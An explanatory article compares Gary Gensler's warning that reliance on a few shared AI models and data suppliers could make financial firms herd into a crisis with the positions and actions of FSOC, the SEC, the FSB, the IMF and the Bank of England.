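# Gary Gensler's warning about AI and financial crises, compared with the views of FSOC, the FSB, the IMF and the Bank of England

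## Gensler's argument that shared AI models could cause a financial crisis

Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from April 2021 to January 2025, argued in speeches and interviews that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a financial crisis. He reasoned that banks, funds and insurers would come to rely on the same few AI models or data suppliers, and would then all make the same mistake at once. He had made this argument in 2020 as a professor at MIT, where he now teaches again, and he still defends it.

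Gensler's argument is about systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system as a whole stops working properly. Much of it depends on regulators' distinction between microprudential policy, which concerns the soundness of individual firms, and macroprudential policy, which concerns the stability of the whole system.

The five public bodies in this debate have very different powers. The SEC, an independent agency, writes and enforces the rules for US stock exchanges, brokers, investment advisers and companies that sell securities to the public. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress created after the 2008 crisis, brings together the US financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary. It can place a large nonbank firm under Federal Reserve supervision, but otherwise it mostly monitors risks and makes recommendations. The Financial Stability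 Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 and some other economies, and its recommendations are not legally binding. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in difficulty and examines the economies and financial systems of its roughly 190 member countries, but it does not regulate firms. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, supervises banks and insurers, and its Financial Policy Committee can direct UK regulators to act against threats to the whole financial system.

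### The 2020 paper

Gensler developed the argument with Lily Bailey, then an MIT student working as a research assistant. Their paper, *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), examined deep learning, the branch of AI that finds patterns in data by adjusting thousands to billions of numerical settings in a layered network. Large language models came out of the same technique. Gensler and Bailey granted that deep learning could make finance more efficient and open it to more people, but they worried about the stage when nearly everyone uses it. In a passage reproduced in Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, they hypothesized that deep learning "may lead to increased systemic risk". Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes a firmer sentence from elsewhere in the paper: "We conclude that deep learning is likely to increase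 systemic risks."

The paper names three sources of fragility. The first is uniformity, or monoculture, in which most firms depend on the same few models or datasets and so share the same errors. The second is interconnectedness. Firms have ties to each other and to common suppliers, so a failure at one can spread to others. The third is gaps in regulation, because existing rules were written for older kinds of data analysis.

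Gensler and Bailey then described five ways deep learning could make these worse, beginning with data. Deep learning needs huge datasets, and the business of collecting them tends toward monopoly. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, gives their example from outside finance, the dominance of Google Maps, Google Earth and Waze in traffic data. Gensler and Bailey wrote that models trained on the same dataset will probably make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep", which leads to herding, where many market participants make the same decision at the same time. Newer data, such as records from smartphones, wearable devices and car sensors, do not cover even one full financial cycle, so all models trained only on these records lack data from a downturn.

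The second pathway is model design. Few people know how to build these systems, and they tend to have similar backgrounds. Gensler and Bailey also pointed to an "apprentice effect", the affinity among people who trained together. They cited the credit-rating business before 2008 as a precedent. Investors relied on three agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, to judge collateralized debt obligations (securities made by pooling loans and selling the pool in slices). When the agencies misjudged those securities, everyone who had trusted the ratings made the same mistake.

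The third part of the argument is that both gaps in regulation and tighter rules could add to the risk. Lightly regulated startups will probably adopt deep learning faster than big banks or small community lenders, which could draw business toward the firms that supervisors watch least. Tighter rules could make firms' models more alike. If supervisors are comfortable with only some kinds of model, firms will choose those, or buy from a few large suppliers that nobody will blame them for choosing.

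The remaining two pathways are algorithmic coordination and the user interface. Models at different firms might respond to one another and converge on a common strategy without anyone arranging it, and supervisors might recognize this only afterwards. If brokers and banks all use similar chatbots as their interface for investment advice, their customers could buy or sell a whole class of assets together, even when the firms' own traders disagree.

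Universität Hamburg's summary of the paper divides the remedies into firm-level and system-wide ones. Within firms, Gensler and Bailey wanted each institution to map its own dependence on data, practice good "model hygiene" and hold buffers against losses. They also wanted regulators to offer more than one way of meeting a rule, so that the rule would not push every firm toward one model. For the system, they proposed mapping firms' dependence on outside suppliers, with stress tests among the tools, and horizontal reviews, in which a supervisor examines the same question across many firms at once. They also proposed buffers for the network as well as for the firm, and intervention after trouble has started. According to Axios, the paper also suggested checking each deep learning result against a simpler linear model that people can interpret. Gensler and Bailey wrote that even all these measures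 together were "insufficient to the task".

### From economies of scale to a crisis

The paper's pathways share one causal chain, which Gensler later put more simply. It starts with the economics of the AI industry. Gensler (2023), in *"Isaac Newton to AI" Remarks before the National Press Club*, argued that AI's need for data and computing power gives the largest suppliers an advantage. Other companies then build their applications on a base model, a large general AI model that serves many uses. Those applications generate more data, which the supplier uses to refine the base model, and the better model attracts more applications. Gensler expected this loop to lead to "one or a small number of platforms". Gensler (2024), in *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a speech at Yale Law School, pointed out that earlier technology markets had produced one leading search engine, one leading retail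 platform and three leading cloud providers. He added that all three cloud providers already had ties to leading AI companies.

Next, thousands of financial firms take their forecasts from those few models or from a data aggregator, a company that collects data from many sources and sells it to many firms. Because the firms receive the same signal, they make the same trades or loans. If the signal is wrong, they all make the same mistake and discover it at the same time.

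Gensler's usual example was mortgages. He argued in October 2023 that whoever assembled a big enough pool of good mortgage data would become the supplier that "everybody is going to have to go to", as CFO Dive reported. He and Bailey were thinking of Intercontinental Exchange, which had come to dominate the mortgage-data business by buying MERS, Ellie Mae and Simplifile. Suppose that no computer malfunctions, but such a pool of data understates how many borrowers in some region will default. Every lender that uses the data, whatever its model, will lend too much there and charge too little. The extra lending pushes up house prices, which makes default look even rarer. When borrowers do start to default, all the lenders discover the error within the same few months and cut back at the same time.

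A short calculation gives a sense of how much the sharing matters. It is an illustration, and comes from neither Gensler nor Bailey. Let N firms forecast the same quantity, say next year's mortgage defaults. Each firm's error has variance s², a measure of how widely its forecasts miss, and the errors of any two firms have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Adding up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, and dividing by N², gives the variance of the average error across all firms:

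s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

With 100 firms and r = 0, this comes to 0.01s². Some firms' overestimates cancel others' underestimates, so the market as a whole is nearly right. With r = 0.8, it comes to 0.802s², about eighty times as much. The 100 firms then provide about as much diversity as 1.25 independent firms, and adding more hardly helps, because the figure can never fall below rs².

A firm cannot detect the difference by validating its own model. A validator compares the firm's forecasts with what happened and so measures s², which is the same in both cases. Measuring the correlation r also requires competitors' errors, which the firm cannot see. Validation can even favor a change that increases the variance of the average error. Suppose a shared model halves each firm's error variance. Every validator in the industry will approve the switch, yet the variance of the average error will rise from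 0.01s² to 0.401s². This is why Gensler told the National Press Club that model risk management, the checks a firm makes on its own models, would need updating but "will not be sufficient". A supervisor has to examine firms together to estimate r, which is the purpose of the horizontal reviews in the 2020 paper.

The eightyfold increase makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that firms' errors were unrelated before AI. Long before deep learning, firms read the same economic news, hired from the same schools and relied on the same three rating agencies. If r was already 0.5, a rise to 0.8 increases the variance of the average error by about 60 percent, which is serious but much smaller. The added risk therefore depends heavily on how far AI raises the correlation above its earlier level, which researchers have begun to test with experiments.

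A shared error can cause a crisis only if firms act on the common forecast by trading in the same direction, and they may not. A pension fund investing for thirty years and a day trader can trade in opposite directions on the same forecast. Borrowing matters even more. An investor who owns shares outright can keep them through a 10 percent fall, but one who put up a tenth of the price and borrowed the rest loses that whole stake and must sell, which pushes the price down for other investors.

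Gensler's historical examples bear this out. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *'Deep learning' foreshadows risks, says Gensler* lists the episodes of herding he has cited: the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, certain dot-com stocks, and subprime mortgages before 2008. The dot-com crash did its damage mostly through share prices, and Gensler has said that the recession after it was not deep. The subprime losses fell on heavily indebted banks and investors, with far worse results. The nearest precedent for herding by machines, the "flash crash" of 2010, was milder still. High-speed trading algorithms contributed to it, and the US stock market briefly lost over a trillion dollars, then rebounded without wider shocks.

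### What Gensler said in office, and what was "nearly unavoidable"

Gensler made this argument often as SEC chair, more strongly in some settings than in others. His prepared speeches are cautious. At the National Press Club in July 2023, he said that AI "may heighten financial fragility" and that it "may play a central role" in investigators' explanations of a future crisis. He repeated the second remark at Yale in February 2024.

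Gensler went further in interviews. He told the New York Times in August 2023 that he expected the US to end up with two or three foundation models (another name for base models), and that the technology "will be the center of future crises" (Morris and Daniel, 2023, *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. 'will be the center of future crises'*). At an MIT forum, he spoke of a risk that "the crisis of 2027 or the crisis of 2034" would have its roots in predictive data analytics (OODA Loop, 2023, *Is Deep Learning the Future of Financial Stability or Volatility and Crisis*). He told Bloomberg 2032 or 2028. These loose dates read more as figures of speech than as forecasts.

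His most quoted remark comes from an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times. The Hill's *AI-caused financial crisis 'nearly unavoidable' without regulation* (2023) reports him as saying that an AI-caused crisis was nearly unavoidable within a decade unless regulators acted, and Vice and PYMNTS read the interview the same way. But in the original sentence, which American Action Forum's *Financial Stability and AI* (2023) reproduces, the newspaper quotes only the words "nearly unavoidable" and paraphrases the rest, including the crisis and the deadline.

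Later that month Gensler used the phrase again at the Securities Enforcement Forum in Washington, and this time CFO Dive printed the whole sentence. After describing the single pool of mortgage data, he said, "I think that's nearly unavoidable — that you'll have that concentration". The phrase there refers to concentration, which fits his other remarks. *Gensler Warns AI 'Monoculture' May Weaken Financial System* (Jarvis, 2024) reports his prediction in January 2024 that a handful of entities will inevitably dominate, and at Yale he said "we're bound to see" the same concentration in AI as in search and cloud computing. He may have applied the phrase to the crisis itself when he spoke to the Financial Times, but no full quotation shows it. The evidence better supports the view that he considered the concentration of data and models nearly unavoidable and expected a crisis. "I do think we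 will in the future have a financial crisis," he told the paper, after which people would discover that everyone had relied on one model or one data aggregator.

In the Financial Times interview, Gensler also explained why regulators would struggle. "Most of our regulation is about individual institutions," he said, whereas this was a "horizontal" problem running across all of them. Many of the technology companies involved are also outside the SEC's authority. He said the SEC's own proposed rule of July 2023, on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics, did not solve the horizontal problem. In POLITICO's *SEC chair Gensler on AI's threat to Wall Street*, he called for Washington's regulators to work together in a new way, and he also raised the matter with FSOC.

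At Yale, Gensler first compared the risk to the 2013 film *Her*, in which a man in love with his virtual assistant learns that it is also talking to 8,316 other people. He asked the audience to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one base model or data source. He used the comparison again in an SEC video in October 2024, which *Chair Gensler Comments on Systemic Risk in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes. The comparison mixes two different dangers. In the film the assistant goes offline, and an outage of that kind is a problem of third-party dependency, meaning reliance on an outside supplier whose failure would disrupt its customers. A backup supplier would help with that. The other danger is herding, in which the model keeps running and all the institutions keep following its advice. A backup that learned from the same data wouldn't help with herding, because it would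 give the same bad advice.

Gensler was speaking for himself in these speeches and interviews. Both speeches open with the customary notice that the views are his own as chair and that he does not speak for his fellow commissioners or the staff. The Commission acts by a vote of its members, so his remarks were not Commission findings that AI threatens financial stability.

### Since leaving the SEC

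Gensler (2026), in *On AI in Finance*, a podcast interview from May, stands by his argument. He thinks the 2020 paper "still has relevance", and he now places the crisis "maybe in the 2030s", toward the later end of his earlier range. He expects the US and China each to end up with one or two dominant large language models on which much of finance relies. But he also estimates that 80 or 90 percent of the AI in finance is still the machine learning of 2015 to 2020, which looks for patterns to trade or to grade borrowers. If so, most of the industry's models do not yet run on a shared base model, which fits poorly with that part of his argument. For now, common data is more likely to lead them to make the same errors.

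Gensler's recent headlines are about a separate risk, that investors and lenders have put too much money into building AI. Mayor (2026), in *The Fed, AI, and economic uncertainty*, reports his concern at an MIT conference about the gap between AI companies' capital spending, about $400 billion in 2025, and the roughly $50 billion that he estimated generative AI had earned. By November he was telling CNN that AI was "already a bubble" and that a downturn would likely begin before the 2028 election, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*. 黄 (2026), in *前SEC主席重磅研判*, a Chinese-language news report, reports that he expects something like the dot-com bust and milder than 2008. Such a downturn could happen even if no bank had followed a shared model, so a crash in AI shares would not by itself be evidence for the argument he made at the SEC.

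## What FSOC and the SEC said and did about AI risk

As SEC chair, Gensler sat on FSOC with the other US financial regulators. He put his argument to them in December 2023, when the Council approved an annual report that listed AI as a risk for the first time, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The report's AI section dealt mostly with risks inside individual firms. A year later FSOC took up part of Gensler's argument, but since 2025 both FSOC and the SEC have concentrated on helping firms adopt AI.

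### FSOC's 2023 report and Gensler's reply

FSOC devoted about two pages of its 2023 annual report to AI. It noted that financial firms already used AI to detect fraud, serve customers, review documents and decide on consumer loans. It said AI could expose a firm to cyberattacks and to losses from faulty models. Some systems are "black boxes" whose output the firm cannot explain, which can hide biased or inaccurate results. Data also matter more than in older statistical work, where a person usually chooses the variables beforehand. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, can make errors in convincing prose and answer the same question differently at different times.

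FSOC recommended that regulators monitor AI and that both regulators and financial firms build expertise in it. It proposed no new rules, and said that existing requirements, such as those on risk management and fair lending, may already apply.

In the AI section, FSOC does not argue that firms might herd or that many might come to depend on one model. It comes closest in a passage on overfitting, which happens when a model matches its training data so closely that it fails in new conditions. Gensler and Bailey had worried that many models trained on the same short run of data would all fail in the same downturn. FSOC treated overfitting as a weakness in a single model that the firm using the model should control.

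Some press coverage made the report look closer to Gensler's view than it was. National Mortgage News' *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI* (2023) ran a photograph of Gensler with his own remark from the meeting, a warning that firms might herd on a common signal and "may not even know it".

In *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), Gensler supported the report but said it covered only the "micro level" of explainability, bias and accuracy. He told the Council that the dominance of a few AI platforms or data aggregators was a "macro level" issue that went beyond that discussion. He repeated that updated guidance on model risk management "will not be sufficient", and thought the Council's members would need "new thinking" on system-wide policy. He suggested they start with how far firms depend on a common model or data aggregator, but did not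 propose a specific rule.

FSOC had good reasons to start with individual firms. Its members knew the harms on its list and had powers to deal with them. If a bank cannot explain why its credit model rejects applicants, the bank's examiners can press it to fix the model, and fair lending law applies whatever technology the bank uses. Herding was still a prediction, and Gensler told the Council only what AI "may" do, citing no case in which shared AI models had moved a whole market.

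A hasty or badly designed rule against herding might also have caused more of it. Gensler and Bailey had warned that strict regulation could push firms toward the few models that supervisors find comfortable. Such a rule would have needed a definition of AI, and FSOC pointed out that some regression methods in use for decades arguably count as AI.

This defense depends on what the monitoring covers. FSOC recommended monitoring "AI innovation and usage" in general terms and did not call on regulators to compare the models and data that different firms use. FSOC can also place nonbank firms under Federal Reserve supervision, but that power would not help much either, because it covers only companies mainly engaged in finance and so excludes developers of general AI models.

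### FSOC takes up herding in 2024

In June 2024 FSOC and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a conference on AI and financial stability. Lee (2024) said in *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council* that FSOC had not hosted such an event in almost a decade. People from more than 75 organizations took part, and many wanted risk controls in proportion to the benefits of innovation. FSOC's AI Working Group also spent the year studying the risks. Treasury asked the public how financial firms use AI and reported on the responses in December 2024.

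FSOC's 2024 annual report did raise the possibility of herding, the problem that Gensler said was missing a year earlier. FSOC wrote that if several institutions rely on the same vendor, similar data, or common assumptions and methods, their credit assessments could become correlated and their traders could herd. This could "amplify volatility" and make it harder for firms to raise cash in a crisis.

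In its 2024 report, FSOC also said that errors from a common vendor were more likely to spread among smaller banks and credit unions, because they lack the staff to examine what they buy. Errors confined to small firms could still be serious, since the savings and loan crisis, one of Gensler's examples, ran through many small lenders. FSOC noted that an attacker who corrupts a common dataset could harm many firms at once. It also acknowledged that regulators may struggle to detect concentration, because the sources behind complex systems are not always visible.

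Unlike Gensler, however, FSOC did not predict that two or three models would dominate finance or estimate how likely a crisis was. Its main recommendation was still to monitor AI, although it now supported building expertise across agencies to analyze "potential systemic risks". AI was not among its four priorities for the year, which were nonbank finance, the Treasury market, climate risk and digital assets.

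FSOC made its most practical proposal for dealing with common suppliers in a separate section of the report. It asked Congress to give the regulators of credit unions and housing finance, and "other relevant agencies", adequate powers to examine the outside companies that serve the firms they regulate. The agencies could then at least find out how many firms depend on one supplier.

### FSOC under Scott Bessent

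Scott Bessent became Treasury Secretary, and so chair of FSOC, in January 2025. In his opening letter to FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), he argued that looking for vulnerabilities is important, but that financial stability also requires economic growth and economic security, by which he meant secure domestic production and access to essential resources. He reasoned that when incomes rise, debts shrink relative to earnings and more borrowers repay, so rules that slow growth can undermine stability. He also said that regulators rarely add up the combined cost of all their rules.

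The report applies this reasoning to AI in a section titled "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability". Most of the section describes benefits, such as loans to people with little credit history and better detection of fraud. Much less of it covers the risks, which are misuse by criminals, cyber and national security threats, and small banks' dependence on outside suppliers. FSOC also advised financial firms to watch their exposure to AI companies with high share prices. This concern resembles Gensler's recent worry about an investment bubble. The section does not mention herding.

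The omission does not show that FSOC studied herding and rejected it. The 2025 report has a different format, and Treasury Secretary Bessent testified to Congress that earlier reports had described "nearly every major market and financial sector" as a vulnerability. FSOC members, including the new SEC chair, Paul Atkins, approved the report unanimously, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on December 11, 2025* (2025).

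Bessent's case for growth also doesn't answer Gensler's warning, because a model can make every bank that uses it more productive and still lead them all to make the same error. In Gensler's mortgage example, growth would look healthy until the error was discovered.

Bessent's letter announced a "new" AI working group, though FSOC already had one in 2024 with different tasks. The new group is to look for ways AI can strengthen the financial system, find uses for it within the agencies, give firms a forum to identify "regulatory impediments" to adopting it, and monitor risks to financial stability. FSOC also narrowed its request to Congress in 2025, asking for powers over outside suppliers only for the housing finance regulator, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Those powers might help with a dominant supplier of mortgage data, but they would do little about a model that banks and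 funds share.

From March to May 2026, FSOC and Treasury held four roundtables with banks, insurers, asset managers, technology companies and regulators. Participants at the first argued that a firm's failure to adopt AI can itself threaten financial stability, according to U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). Criminals already use AI for cyberattacks and fraud, and a bank with older defenses is easier to attack. In U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for FSOC, similarly said that regulation from a different era can make firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance "can become a source of financial stability risk".

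The argument is reasonable for cyber defense but weaker for trading and lending, where Gensler worried about rapid adoption of the same tool. The last roundtable, in May, was about financial stability, but the U.S. Treasury's account of it covers jobs, growth, and shortages of energy and hardware, and does not mention herding.

At the same event, Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, discussed recent revisions to the model risk management guidance that Gensler had called insufficient. He said the guidance is not meant to apply to generative AI or to AI agents, which are systems that can take actions, such as placing an order, with some independence from people.

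Checks designed for a credit-scoring formula may not suit a chatbot that answers the same question in several ways, which is a reason to leave generative AI out of the guidance. Firms at the March roundtable had also asked for more modern expectations on validating it. But part of FSOC's defense in 2023 was that existing requirements might cover AI. Firms still have general duties to manage risk, but the more specific guidance now excludes the kind of AI most likely to run on a shared base model. If Gensler is right that most AI in finance is still older machine learning, the gap is small for now, though it will grow as firms switch to generative AI.

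In July 2026, FSOC's members heard from the working group and discussed what AI means for labor and capital markets, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). Staff were then still planning the 2026 annual report, which had not appeared by the start of December. The AI sections of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports contain no estimate of how many firms share a model or a dataset.

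### The SEC's proposed rule on predictive data analytics

The SEC had meanwhile proposed a rule on AI that benefits financial firms at their customers' expense. Gensler treated that problem as separate from herding, which people sometimes assume the rule was meant to address. In the July 2023 speech in which he warned of herding, he also said he had asked his staff for rules on the customer problem, CoinDesk (2023) reported. The Commission issued the proposal nine days later, after a 3–2 vote, according to JD Supra.

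The rule would have applied to brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology in their dealings with investors (SEC, 2023). A firm would have had to determine whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. It would also have needed written policies and records to show that it had done this.

A broker that earns a commission on each trade might use its app to learn which notifications get customers to trade more often, even when the extra trades cost them money. The proposed rule would have required the broker to address that conflict of interest. If a thousand advisers all followed one model's recommendation to sell the same bonds, the combined sales could cause a crash. The rule would have left that advice alone as long as no adviser put its own interests ahead of its clients'.

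The SEC chose to address conflicts of interest because it already had law to build on. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) explains that existing rules in many cases require brokers and advisers to disclose, reduce or eliminate conflicts. The Commission worried that software could spread a conflict to far more people, far faster, than a human salesperson could. Herding, by contrast, may breach no duty to any customer, and it can start with banks and mortgage lenders, which the SEC does not supervise.

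The industry objected that the proposal was too broad. The SEC's description of the technology covered lookup tables and correlation matrices as well as AI. The trade group IRI argued that the rule would burden firms' use of ordinary data tools and could discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025, two months after Atkins became chair. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the withdrawal notice, states that the Commission did not intend to issue final rules and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The withdrawal removed a possible protection for investors but made little difference to the risk of herding.

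Another of the 14 proposals that the SEC dropped that day may have mattered more. According to the SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), it would have set conditions for investment advisers' outsourcing of certain services and collected information about the suppliers. If those suppliers had included AI and data companies, the SEC could have begun to see which advisers depended on the same ones. Gensler and Bailey had recommended that kind of mapping in 2020.

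### The SEC under Paul Atkins

Atkins has talked about AI mainly as a benefit to markets, and he says it does not need an entirely new set of rules. In his speech at the March roundtable, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026), he said that public companies should disclose AI developments if a reasonable shareholder would consider the information important, the same test that applies to other news. He opposed special checklists for each new technology. He also described the SEC's AI Task Force, set up in August 2025 to bring AI into the agency's own work. One of its purposes is to help evaluate "market-wide risks", so in principle the SEC could use AI to look for herding, though Atkins did not mention this.

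Atkins (2026) came closest to Gensler's argument in May, when he warned in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that if firms across the industry adopt the same tools, "errors could propagate at an alarming speed." His remedy was to hold each firm responsible for the results of the tools it uses. That gives a firm a reason to test its model carefully, but the firm still cannot see whether its competitors are making the same mistake.

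Atkins also promised that the SEC "will not dictate which models firms must use". Gensler and Bailey would have agreed with that, but they expected the economics of AI to make firms' models more alike even without SEC instruction.

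## How the FSB, the IMF and the Bank of England see the risk

The FSB, the IMF and the Bank of England all accept that AI could lead firms to herd and treat this as a problem for the whole financial system, but none has joined Gensler in expecting a crisis from it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because the three bodies draw on one another's reports. The IMF and the Bank also belong to the FSB, and the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, chairs it.

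### The FSB's four vulnerabilities

The FSB published a report on AI and machine learning in 2017, three years before Gensler and Bailey's paper. In it, the FSB warned that AI could link firms and markets in unexpected ways, for instance when institutions use data sources that used to be unrelated. It also thought firms might come to depend on outside suppliers that are important to the whole financial system but are outside financial regulators' authority. Gensler later made much the same points.

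The FSB also observed that hedge funds were using machine learning to look for "uncorrelated returns", meaning profits that do not rise and fall with everyone else's. This gives some reason to doubt that trading firms will all settle on one model, since a signal that every competitor has is worth little. Lenders have less incentive to differ, because a bank that predicts defaults accurately profits from the prediction even if its rivals have the same one.

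In November 2024 the FSB (2024) identified four vulnerabilities that AI could amplify: dependence on a few outside suppliers, market correlations, cyber risks, and weaknesses in firms' models, data and governance. It did not rank them. "Market correlations" is its term for what Gensler calls herding, and like him it traces the problem to firms' use of the same models and data. The FSB said AI could also reduce these correlations by letting fund managers tailor portfolios to each client, since investors might then hold a wider variety of assets and have less reason to sell the same ones.

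The FSB thought existing rules covered many of these vulnerabilities but might have gaps. It asked national authorities to check for gaps, collect better data, and improve their own skills, including by using AI.

### What regulators can measure

A year later the FSB found that regulators had little information about herding. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of FSB members, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. A large majority collected data on how financial firms use AI, but few collected any on AI-related market correlations. Fewer than half gathered monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. A few asked firms to rank herding against other risks, but these rankings show only what firms worry about.

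Inconsistent definitions also make it hard to measure how many firms rely on the same model. Some firms that buy a model and modify it report it as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. If fifty banks all adapted the same base model and half of them called the result an internal model, a survey would show 25 independent models even though all fifty banks relied on the same one.

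The FSB proposed a range of direct and proxy indicators of vulnerability. For AI suppliers, it suggested measuring how critical a service is to its users, how concentrated the market is, how easily firms could switch, and how much the supplier matters to the system as a whole. Regulators can also use public sources such as patents, job advertisements and company filings. These are inexpensive, but the FSB acknowledged that they mostly track adoption. It found, for example, that the largest US banks had filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. These applications are evidence of interest in AI, but they do not show whether the banks' models produce similar results.

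Authorities told the FSB that they struggle to identify what part AI plays in market correlations. Even good trading data would not show whether two funds that sold the same bond on the same morning had used the same model or their managers had read the same news.

The FSB found mixed evidence on whether a few suppliers will dominate. It noted new developers and cheaper open-weight models, which firms can download and adapt, but it also found large technology companies supplying both the models and the computing power to run them. Open-weight models reduce dependence on any one seller, though they would do less to prevent herding if most firms downloaded the same one.

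### The FSB's advice to firms

In June 2026 the FSB turned to what financial firms themselves should do. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposed 12 practices on matters such as board oversight, testing, human supervision and supplier management. The FSB called them a "menu" and said they were not an international standard. It published the final version in October, still with 12 practices, as Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

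The FSB mentions herding at the end of the consultation report's list of risks from outside suppliers, where it explains that common models, data or infrastructure can produce correlated behavior and worsen a shortage of cash or a fall in prices. The report's 12 practices are for individual firms. The FSB reasons that responsible adoption by firms reduces the risk to the system. That is true of many dangers, such as badly tested models and poor cyber defenses, but much less true of herding, because a hundred banks could follow all 12 practices, test carefully and still choose the same model.

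The FSB's advice also has to account for the downsides of avoiding AI. The FSB pointed out that a firm without AI may struggle to detect fraud, and described a large bank whose AI agent proposes new fraud-detection rules for staff to approve. The agent helped cut fraud losses by more than 20 percent in six months. A policy that slowed AI adoption to prevent herding would sacrifice some of these gains.

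Andrew Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned governments in August about frontier AI, the most capable models available, and about the danger of a disorderly fall in markets. He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders", according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. In October the FSB listed AI among the current risks, along with volatile government bonds and private credit, as Basar (2026) reported in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

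### The IMF's evidence from patents and funds

In October 2024, the IMF published "Advances in Artificial Intelligence: Implications for Capital Market Activities", a chapter of its *Global Financial Stability Report*. The IMF found that AI's share of patent applications related to algorithmic trading had risen from 19 percent in 2017 to more than half in every year since 2020. It took this as a sign that a wave of new trading technology was coming.

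Patents are an indirect measure of trading. A firm may patent a method it never uses or keep its best method secret, and two firms that both use AI may make opposite trades. The figures are good evidence that trading firms were investing in AI, but they don't show much about whether the firms' models were becoming more alike.

The IMF compared exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like shares, and found that those run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share fund did so less than once a year. Some of the AI-driven funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, when the pandemic began, and the IMF thought this could point to herd-like selling in a crisis.

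Turnover measures how much a fund trades but not in which direction. If one AI-driven fund sells a share and another buys it, both can have high turnover even though they aren't herding. Many investors without AI also traded heavily in March 2020. A better test would measure whether, week by week, AI-driven funds bought and sold the same shares more often than ordinary funds did. The IMF's result supports Gensler's argument only weakly.

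The IMF also interviewed investors, academics and AI vendors about the risks of wider use of generative AI in capital markets. Herding and market concentration ranked highest, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). This is herding's highest ranking in the three bodies' work, but it reflects the interviewees' opinions and is not an estimate of how likely herding is.

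The IMF's remedies are more concrete than the FSB's. It suggested that regulators and exchanges consider new or revised circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast. A halt gives people time to check whether a model has made a mistake, so it is useful in a sudden crash like the one in 2010. It would not help with Gensler's mortgage example, in which lenders misprice loans for years before anyone notices.

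The IMF also wanted authorities to review margin requirements, the rules on how much collateral investors must put up when they borrow to trade or hold derivatives. When prices swing sharply, lenders and clearing houses demand more collateral, and investors who cannot provide it have to sell. If the requirements are already adequate in calm periods, they need to rise less in a crisis, which limits forced sales whether AI or ordinary panic started the selling.

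The IMF recommended more disclosure by hedge funds and other nonbanks, including about AI. It also wanted regulated firms to map the data, models and technology their AI depends on, much as Gensler and Bailey had proposed.

### The Bank of England's four channels

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) takes a macroprudential view of AI. In its April 2025 paper, the FPC wrote that firms' collective behavior can threaten financial stability even when each firm manages its own risks well. Gensler had told FSOC in 2023 that its report lacked this perspective. The FPC identified four ways AI could do harm.

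The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) sees one source of risk in how banks and insurers use AI to make decisions. If many firms build on the same open-source component or data library, a hidden error could lead them all to misjudge the same risk and misprice loans. The resulting losses could force several large firms to cut lending at the same time. The FPC compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before 2008. The scenario is also very similar to Gensler's mortgage example.

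The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) worried that AI could lead traders to take increasingly similar positions, either because they use the same few models or datasets or because they independently design similar models. The danger is greatest when traders have borrowed heavily and falling prices force them to sell. The Bank had already explored this kind of selling in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which tested how different types of financial firm would respond to the same shock. The FPC acknowledged that AI could also make such episodes rarer by helping firms manage their risks.

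Dependence on AI suppliers is another risk. If many banks serve customers through the same few models, an outage could stop those banks from making urgent payments. The FPC cited the worldwide IT failure of July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike and interrupted some banking and payment services.

The UK addresses this danger through the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets the Treasury designate an outside supplier as a "critical third party". Regulators can then set rules for the services that supplier provides to the financial sector. The Bank, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority published those rules in November 2024. The FPC expected that some suppliers of AI models and data could eventually qualify.

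The regime can make a supplier prepare for an outage, but it would do little about herding. The Treasury may also have no single company to designate for the open-source components that worry the FPC.

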